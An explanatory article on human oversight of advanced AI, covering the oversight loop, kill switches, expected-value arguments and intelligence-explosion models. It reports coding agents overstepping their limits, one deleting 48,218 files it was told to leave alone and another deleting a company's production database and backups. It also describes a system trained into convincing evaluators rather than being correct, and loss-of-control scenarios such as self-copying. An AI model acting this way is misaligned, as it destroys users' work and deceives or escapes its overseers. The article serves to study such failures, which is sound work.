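# Human oversight of advanced AI, and why it may fail when capabilities grow fast or suddenly

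## What human oversight of advanced AI consists of

Human oversight of an AI system means that people observe and judge what the system does, and can correct or stop it. Researchers have studied oversight of automatic processes for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where an operator watches the process and takes over when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now makes human oversight a legal requirement for any AI system the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt it with a "stop" button. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the Act also expects overseers to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it came from a machine.

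### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, summarise a contract or work through a physics problem. Models soon lose the "frontier" label as stronger ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the strongest models. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research.

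An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Given a bug to fix, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists, company staff and officials discussed in Singapore that May, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. Overseeing agents is therefore awkward, since people mostly use them to avoid having to watch the work.

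Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent could learn to go to that place instead of to the coin without anyone seeing a difference. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, though it was as skilled as before. A badly chosen training target can have a similar effect. In another experiment that the report describes, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct.

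Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A hypothetical example is a model that has copied itself to servers its developer cannot find. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of the term, and two prominent definitions differ in strictness. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it is enough that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a company's shutdown command worked only nine times in ten, that would arguably be loss of control under the Code's definition but not under the report's.

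### Five steps, and a case from September 2026

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop. An overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors again because the intervention has changed the situation. In one of their examples, a radiologist notices that a tool for detecting bleeding in head scans has missed a bleed, concludes that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. When the system acts by itself, the return to monitoring should count as a separate step, because the system may not stop when ordered to. Oversight then has five steps: observe, judge, decide, stop, and confirm that the system has stopped.

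*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. The details come from the developer's Reddit post, which the Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026) retells. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten recovery jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent failed to recognise the pointers, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 of the developer's working files as well as the roughly 7,300 that were meant to be deleted.

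To observe the problem in time, the developer would have had to watch the deletions as they ran, at about 500 a second. Instead, the developer learned of the damage from the agent, which reported it once the job was over. Judging the deletions would also have been hard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person monitoring an agent needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. Here the bad action was not even unusual, because deleting files was part of the task, so an observer would have had to notice that these were the wrong files.

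Deciding was probably the easy part, because one person owned the files and needed nobody's permission. In a large company whose customers depend on the service, it could well be the slowest step. Stopping would have taken one keystroke, which at the 50-second mark would have saved about half the files if the deletions ran at an even pace. To confirm the stop, the developer would then have had to check that nothing the agent had started was still running, and see what was left. A quick look could have been misleading, because Git, the tool that stores past versions of the files, still listed thousands of file names after the accident even though their contents were gone.

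Nobody lost control of an AI system here in either of the official senses. The agent raised the alarm itself, and nothing in the account suggests that it would have resisted an order to stop, but the order would have come too late.

In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder said a single command to the cloud provider deleted everything, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A stop button is of little use against a single command because there is no point partway through at which to press it. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered its data,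 according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which warned that some of the details came from the chatbot. The damage was limited because somebody could undo the deletion, not because anyone reacted quickly. The Singapore Consensus includes the ability to reverse an agent's actions in what it calls interruptibility, alongside the ability to pause, redirect and stop the agent.

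### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, split what most people call human oversight into two parts. Control is operational and happens before or while a system runs. People build limits into the software, confine the agent to a sealed-off test environment, or shut the system down. Oversight, in their narrower sense, is either governance and management or comes after the event, through audits, incident reports, liability and the correction of wrong decisions. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often serves to detect and repair them or to give people a reason to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision", but laws and most of the literature use "human oversight" for both.

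In the September case, a setting that denied the agent any access to the live folders would have been control. The instruction to leave those folders alone was a weaker safeguard because it depended on the agent knowing where they were. Reading the logs the next morning is oversight, which came too late for this developer but may help the next one.

Oversight and control are not always easy to tell apart. Manheim and Homewood class watching in real time and stepping in as "active oversight", although stepping in is itself control. They also accept that a factory line with a human quality inspector can be described either as an automated line that somebody oversees or as a single system with control built in. Their more important claim, which doesn't depend on a sharp distinction, is that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some form of control, because spotting a failure prevents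 nothing if no one can act on it. They argue that liability rules and reviews after the fact are insufficient to prevent loss of control.

### Approving, watching, reviewing

A person can approve each of an AI system's actions before it happens, watch and intervene, or review actions afterwards. These roles are usually called "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over" or "after" the loop, though writers use the terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two more clearly by what happens if the person does nothing. An action cannot take place without the approval of a person in the loop, but it goes ahead unless a person on the loop prevents it. An approval button and a 30-second window for a veto may look much alike on a screen, but if the overseer is away, only the approval button stops the system from acting.

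Reviewing afterwards can only change what the system does next time. Baum and Laux distinguish watching from reviewing by whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes, so a nightly check of decisions that go out in the morning still counts as watching. They also describe influencing a system in advance. A driver cannot correct an automatic emergency brake while it is braking, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. They suggest that this may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to correct in the moment.

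*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarizes the weaknesses of each position. Approving every action is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but catches harm to individuals late. Both that work and the Singapore Consensus conclude that people cannot approve every action in a long task, which mostly rules out the first option for agents. In the September case, approving 55,550 deletions at one second each would have taken more than 15 hours. Approving the clean-up as a whole would have taken a moment, but the developer would quite likely have said yes, because cleaning up was part of the job.

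In practice, people move between approving an AI's actions beforehand and interrupting the AI as it works. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than novices did, but also interrupted them more often. The experienced users had largely replaced approval with interruption, which makes their reaction speed matter more.

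### Fast growth and sudden growth

How much time people have also depends on how quickly the systems change. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI matched human experts at most intellectual work one January and far surpassed all of them by the next, the take-off would have lasted a year. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates two properties that people often confuse. Speed is how quickly capability rises, and continuity is whether it rises smoothly or in jumps.

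Here are two imagined systems of measurement points over the same year, with capability on an arbitrary scale:

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but smooth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Sudden | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

Both curves start at 1 and reach 64. In month 8, someone following the smooth curve sees that the figure is 16 and has doubled every two months, so they can predict 64 for month 12. Someone following the sudden curve sees that the figure has stayed at 8 for four months, and would reasonably predict another 8. If a company tests its safeguards at each of these points, the next model on the smooth curve is twice as capable as the last one tested, while the next model on the sudden curve may be eight times as capable, and the safeguards will not have been tested on a model like it.

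Growth can be fast or sudden without being both. The growth in the second row would be slow but still sudden if it were spread over twelve years. AI systems that speed up AI research could make growth fast without any jump, and an unexpected new training method could produce a jump after years of modest progress. Fast growth gives overseers less time to rebuild their tools and procedures for each new generation of systems, even when they can see it coming, while sudden growth comes without warning.

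Manheim and Homewood call it a "speed mismatch" when harm arrives in less time than people need to understand and react. In September 2026 the developer had about 100 seconds, and 48,218 files were lost. With much more capable systems, nobody knows in advance how long people will need to observe, judge, decide, stop the system and confirm that it has stopped, or how long they will have before the harm can no longer be undone. Both times may change from one model to the next.

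## Why keep humans able to watch and stop AI

The worry that people might lose control of their machines is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, told a society in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species.

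In the BBC talk, Turing also pointed out that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the orders will lead to, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. He liked the idea of being surprised by a machine, but someone who cannot predict what a machine will do may also struggle to recognise the right moment to switch it off.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, saw timing as the central problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared the overseer to a driver who sees the danger but brakes only after the car has hit the wall. This can happen with a machine that is faster than the person but no more intelligent. An overseer may also have a working off switch but no idea what the machine is doing. Wiener compared this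 overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the body gives no signal of its own position. Such an overseer "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The delay can last months, as in Wiener's example of an automated factory that makes as many bottles as it can. The owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

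*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Once it existed, people would never have to invent anything again, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A book extract in Gizmodo notes that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening claim and this condition. The condition is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and would somehow have to check its advice. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that the condition could hold, and thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools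 of rabbits.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the best-known modern statement of the problem. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so if they build systems more intelligent than themselves, they must find a way to retain power over those systems forever. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called "can you turn it off" the core of the control problem. But he wants the off switch only as a backup, and thinks developers should first have to prove that their systems will not cross certain lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. No company can give such a proof for today's frontier models. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Russell's warning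 that the companies' race could risk human extinction.

### Four arguments for oversight

One argument is that nobody can yet specify a system's goals completely, or verify that the system has learned them. Russell describes a standard approach in which developers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for the board game Go, where the rules define winning. Outside such games, developers will almost certainly leave something out, and a more capable machine will exploit the omission more thoroughly. Russell compares this to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. Current language models have a somewhat different problem, since their developers train them largely to imitate what people write. Russell argues that the models may pick up human goals this way and pursue them for themselves, instead of helping people achieve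 them. Verification is also hard, because a system that has learned the wrong goal can behave perfectly in training, as the coin-collecting agent did.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, is very likely to have wrong goals. The case for oversight holds even if the probability is much lower. If the essay is right, though, the sensible conclusion is not to build such a system with current methods, however well people could watch it.

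People also need to be able to stop AI systems because some mistakes will appear only in use. Even a developer with the right goals will make errors in the software, the training data or the instructions. Users find these errors, and the developer then withdraws the system, repairs it and releases it again. This works only if the developer can withdraw the system and the first failure is not too severe to recover from.

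Disagreement about AI risk depends partly on that last condition. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. They also compared two AI researchers, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, who both treated human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to manage the dangers through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy holds that an existential failure allows no second chance. LeCun's position arguably depends more on a working off switch than Yampolskiy's does, because gradual development requires being able to withdraw a version that turns out badly.

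A third argument concerns accountability. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan or deletes a customer's records, the victim needs a person or company that can explain what happened, compensate them and correct the mistake, because a court cannot usefully fine a model. But it is unfair to blame people for what they could not see or prevent, so whoever answers for a system needs real power over it. An employee who has to sign off thousands of decisions a day without time to read them lacks that power but still takes the blame for mistakes.

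Accountability can also discourage people from stepping in. An official who wrongly overrides a system is personally at fault, while one who lets the system's error stand can blame the system. Rules agreed beforehand would help, since they give some protection to overseers who follow them. In Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says that companies that have not decided in advance how to respond when something goes wrong "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. A kill switch here means any prepared way to quickly halt an AI system or cut off its ability to act.

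Finally, being able to stop an AI system lets people change course later. People can usually restart a system they stopped by mistake, but they may be unable to undo what a system does if they let it run. This matters even if the system does exactly what its users intended, because people change their minds. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or the ones the same person will have in 2035. If people can still stop the machine in 2035, they don't have to settle that question now.

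A working off switch is not enough if people can no longer do the AI's work themselves. Russell describes a future in which machines manage the whole of civilisation and people gradually lose the ability to do so, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People might still be able to turn the machines off, but the consequences would be too severe for them to do it. A hospital that wants to be able to turn off its diagnostic system has to keep employing and training people who can read the scans.

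### What the ability to stop is worth

Suppose a company is considering whether to deploy a system that has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200. Without oversight, the expected value of deploying it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the company should leave it switched off, which is worth 0.

Now suppose that oversight costs 1 and stops the harm in time with probability *p*. The loss then occurs only if the system goes wrong and the overseers fail to stop it, which has a probability of 0.1 × (1 − *p*). The expected value becomes

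9 − 20 × (1 − *p*) − 1 = 20*p* − 12.

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. The system is worth 6 if overseers succeed nine times in ten, and −2 if they succeed half the time, which is far better than −11 but still worse than not deploying. So a company could truthfully claim that its oversight halves the risk and still be wrong to release the system.

The threshold depends heavily on the size and probability of the harm. In the table, the good outcome is always worth 10 and oversight always subtracts 1.

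| Chance and size of the harm | Value without oversight | Value with oversight | When to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 200 | −11 | 20*p* − 12 | With oversight, if *p* is above 0.6 |
| 10% chance of losing 1,000 | −91 | 100*p* − 92 | With oversight, if *p* is above 0.92 |
| 90% chance of losing 200 | −179 | 180*p* − 180 | Never |
| 1% chance of losing 200 | 7.9 | 2*p* + 6.9 | Always, but oversight pays for itself only if *p* is above 0.5 |

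Bensinger and colleagues expect roughly the situation in the third row, but with far larger losses. Even perfect overseers would only bring the value up to zero.

A faster system lowers *p*. Suppose the overseers take between 0 and 60 minutes to notice a problem and stop the system, with every time in that range equally likely. If the harm becomes irreversible after 48 minutes, they stop it in time in 80% of cases, and the system in the first row is worth 4. If a new version does everything twice as fast, they have 24 minutes, so *p* falls to 0.4 and the value falls to −4, even though the new version is no more likely to go wrong and the overseers respond as quickly as before.

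This simplified example assumes that overseers never halt a system that is working properly, and that somebody knows *p*. Nobody knows *p* for rare and severe failures, because there have been too few cases to estimate it. Drills can measure how quickly people react to a simulated failure, but a real one may look different.

### Oversight slows useful work

Overseers cost money, and waiting for them slows work down. For many everyday uses, this objection to oversight is correct. In the last row of the table, a company whose overseers catch fewer than half the failures would do better without them. The natural reply is to match oversight to the stakes, with little for a system that suggests film titles and a lot for one that can change a power grid's settings. This works as long as people can tell in advance which uses are dangerous, which is harder with general-purpose agents because the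 same agent may do both low-stakes and high-stakes work.

The company also may not bear the whole loss. If the company in the first row bears only 20 of the 200, deploying without oversight is worth +7 to the company and −11 to everyone combined. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and hurts its competitive position. This is a reason to make companies pay for the harm they cause, or to require them to keep a means of stopping their systems.

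The objection from competition between countries is harder to answer. Vinge argued in 1993 that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less able than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, and the headline quotes the objection that superintelligences created in the US would still overwhelm the UK. One can reply that a switch is little disadvantage until somebody uses it, and that a rival's recklessness does not make one's own system safer. This reply is weak if skipping oversight gives the rival a lasting lead, because the careful country then suffers the harm from the rival's system and loses the benefits of its own. Preventing that would require an agreement that also binds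 the rivals.

### Machines sometimes judge better than people

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the draughts programs of 1960 could beat their programmers. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A human supervisor who corrected such a program's moves would make it play worse.

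Unnecessary stops also cause losses. If the overseers in the first row of the table also halt a sound AI system 20% of the time, the company loses another 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, and the threshold for *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.69.

The usual reply is that people can judge whether a task serves their purposes without being better at the task themselves. A taxi passenger who cannot drive still notices when the car is heading for the wrong city. Russell argues that the objectives are in people, not in the machines, so a machine can be more skilled at making decisions without its decisions being better for people. His remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea.

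The reply is convincing for harms that ordinary people can recognise, but much less so when only an expert could see the harm or when it appears years later. Where a machine has a better measured record than people and its individual errors are small, it probably makes sense to stop correcting single decisions and keep only the power to halt the whole system.

### Whoever holds the switch gains power

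Someone who can turn off a system that hospitals, banks and an army depend on can demand a great deal in return for leaving it on. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from "the authorities" each minute. This would allow quick shutdowns, but whoever sends the messages could also shut down any data centre in the world that uses such chips.

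Good (1962) proposed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that there should eventually be a single machine oracle "under the control of the United Nations", mainly to prevent conflict between rival machines. Today's frontier models belong to competing companies in several countries, and no international body controls them.

Defenders of oversight can say that if the off switch were removed, the developer would still decide how to train the system and whom it serves, but outsiders would lose a way to check the developer. That much seems right. They can add that the power to halt a system should be separate from the power to direct it, and that several independent bodies should share the power to halt, under whatever legal powers a state has to order a shutdown.

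Sharing the switch is probably the weakest of the replies, because it makes oversight slower. Three bodies that must all agree are harder to corrupt than one, but they take longer to decide. If sharing the switch reduced *p* from 0.8 to 0.5 in the first row of the table, the system's expected value would fall from 4 to −2. Letting any one of the three bodies halt the system alone would avoid the delay, but then three parties, rather than one, could threaten a shutdown.

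## How AI research by AI could speed up progress

If each new model is better at AI research than the last, AI progress can keep speeding up. In his 1965 article, Good called the extreme case an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think such an explosion is possible but far from certain.

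### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company uses an AI system to do research, such as writing training code or running experiments. The research leads to better software, which gives the company either a more capable model or a way to run the existing one with less computing power. The company then puts the improved system to work on research, so it has better AI researchers or more of them, and they find the next improvement sooner. Better chips would help too, but they take years to design and manufacture, while a company can put a new model to work almost at once. Most analyses therefore hold the stock of computing power fixed and estimate how much progress better software alone could produce.

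The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction. It also assumes that the models are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

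More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, which together show how to run the same AI on half the compute, so the company can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, twice as many as the first, the two of them also need three months and the pace stays the same. Progress speeds up if it takes only four papers, which they finish in two months, and slows down if it takes eight, which they finish in four.

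### The equation

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- *A* is the quality of the AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- *E* is effective research labour, the amount of research that people and AI systems do at a given time.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is below 1, they make less than twice as much, for instance because they duplicate one another's work.
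- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same labour always yields the same percentage improvement. The higher β is, the more labour the next 1% takes.

Once AI does all the research, *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. This proportionality is easy to justify if better software means cheaper software, since halving the cost of running a model doubles the number of copies that the same budget can run. It is more doubtful if better software means smarter models, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues also assume proportionality in this case, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

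Substituting *kA* for *E* gives

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

When *A* doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls. In Davidson's example, if λ is 1, *r* is about 2.4 in the four-paper case and about 0.7 in the eight-paper case.

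### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% (1/1.31) as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality.

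| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. More than half of the improvement, measured in doublings, comes in the last seven of those months. If the series continued, *A* would reach infinity after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the equation breaks down before then.

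The example's timeline starts only when AI can do all AI research, which it cannot do yet. The example also assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, which may be too slow if millions of AI researchers join at once. On the other hand, it leaves out every bottleneck except diminishing returns, and its λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume the opposite, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

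### How well anyone knows r

The values in the example are averages from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three fields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values at which progress would fade. Tadepalli lists other estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to a range of 1 to 4 in a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

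*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this uncertainty matters. It fits an illustrative probability distribution to the first of the three intervals, which gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. In those cases, the equation reaches infinity after a median of 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, because growth is very slow when *r* is only slightly above 1.

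A common way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli does this for the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Most other estimates use the efficiency of training instead, and nobody knows whether the two have the same *r*.

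Past data may also make *r* look too high. Software improved while companies were rapidly adding compute, and some of the improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains unless it is trained with a lot of compute. If compute stopped growing, software progress would probably slow down, and *r* would be lower than the record suggests.

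Other omissions lower the estimate. Most studies count only improvements to the main training run and ignore later fine-tuning and better tools for agents. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, though a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, so smarter models could add more than the equation predicts. Research labour is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published in a field, which can miss contributions from neighbouring fields. Economists have tested such equations mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI would in an explosion.

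### Compute and data

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so millions of AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If this number is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute holds research back however many researchers there are.

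Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers' work can easily replace compute. But the largest models also grew enormously. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as those models, each one became more expensive, and the companies could not run many more of them. Counting these experiments instead of raw compute gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve almost nothing.

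The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly off.

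How much AI researchers could speed up progress depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Sometimes they can, and AI researchers might get better at making these predictions. Davidson suggested that abundant AI labour could also save compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping the experiment once the answer is clear, and analysing the results more thoroughly. But better predictions would not help if the discoveries only improve models in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and progress then stops until the company gets more chips.

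Data limits AI progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, because a computer can check the results quickly. AI research partly works this way too, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that are easy to check than across the whole economy.

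### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even a few tasks that only people can do could greatly slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose people do a tenth of the work of a research project and AI does the rest instantly. The project still takes a tenth of the original time, so it can go at most ten times faster. The human share has to keep shrinking for the acceleration to continue.

Tadepalli builds this into a model with two conditions. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, and its cost on the tasks it already does has to fall fast enough. Fast progress on one condition cannot make up for slow progress on the other. If AI becomes ever cheaper at a fixed set of tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If it learns new tasks without becoming cheaper, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more work.

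Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over new tasks using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of that length would automate about 60% of the research work still left to people. That looks fast enough, since the return is 3.45 and the condition requires more than 1. The return on efficiency is 1.07, as mentioned above, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

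Tadepalli then drew random values for the uncertain numbers 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The model assumes that compute for experiments and training never runs short, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest growth.

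### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but Davidson argued that fast software progress would shorten the wait. If researchers made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still get a gain of about 3,300 times. It could also improve an existing model with fine-tuning or better tools, which takes far less time.

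Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If this time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit into any period, so capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much each trip adds. Capability could become infinite if the first trip took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, because infinitely many trips would then fit into four years. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, since every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. More plausibly, growth speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles at a high but steady percentage rate when the loop can get no shorter, and finally levels off near some limit.

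Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the equation above. They assume that each improvement contributes to research only after a fixed delay but immediately makes new ideas harder to find. During any period as long as the delay, all the research is done by models that existed before the period began, so they make only finite progress. Because this holds for each successive period, any fixed delay, however short, prevents the equation from reaching infinity. The proof does not cover a system in which some improvements, such as better tools, take effect at once.

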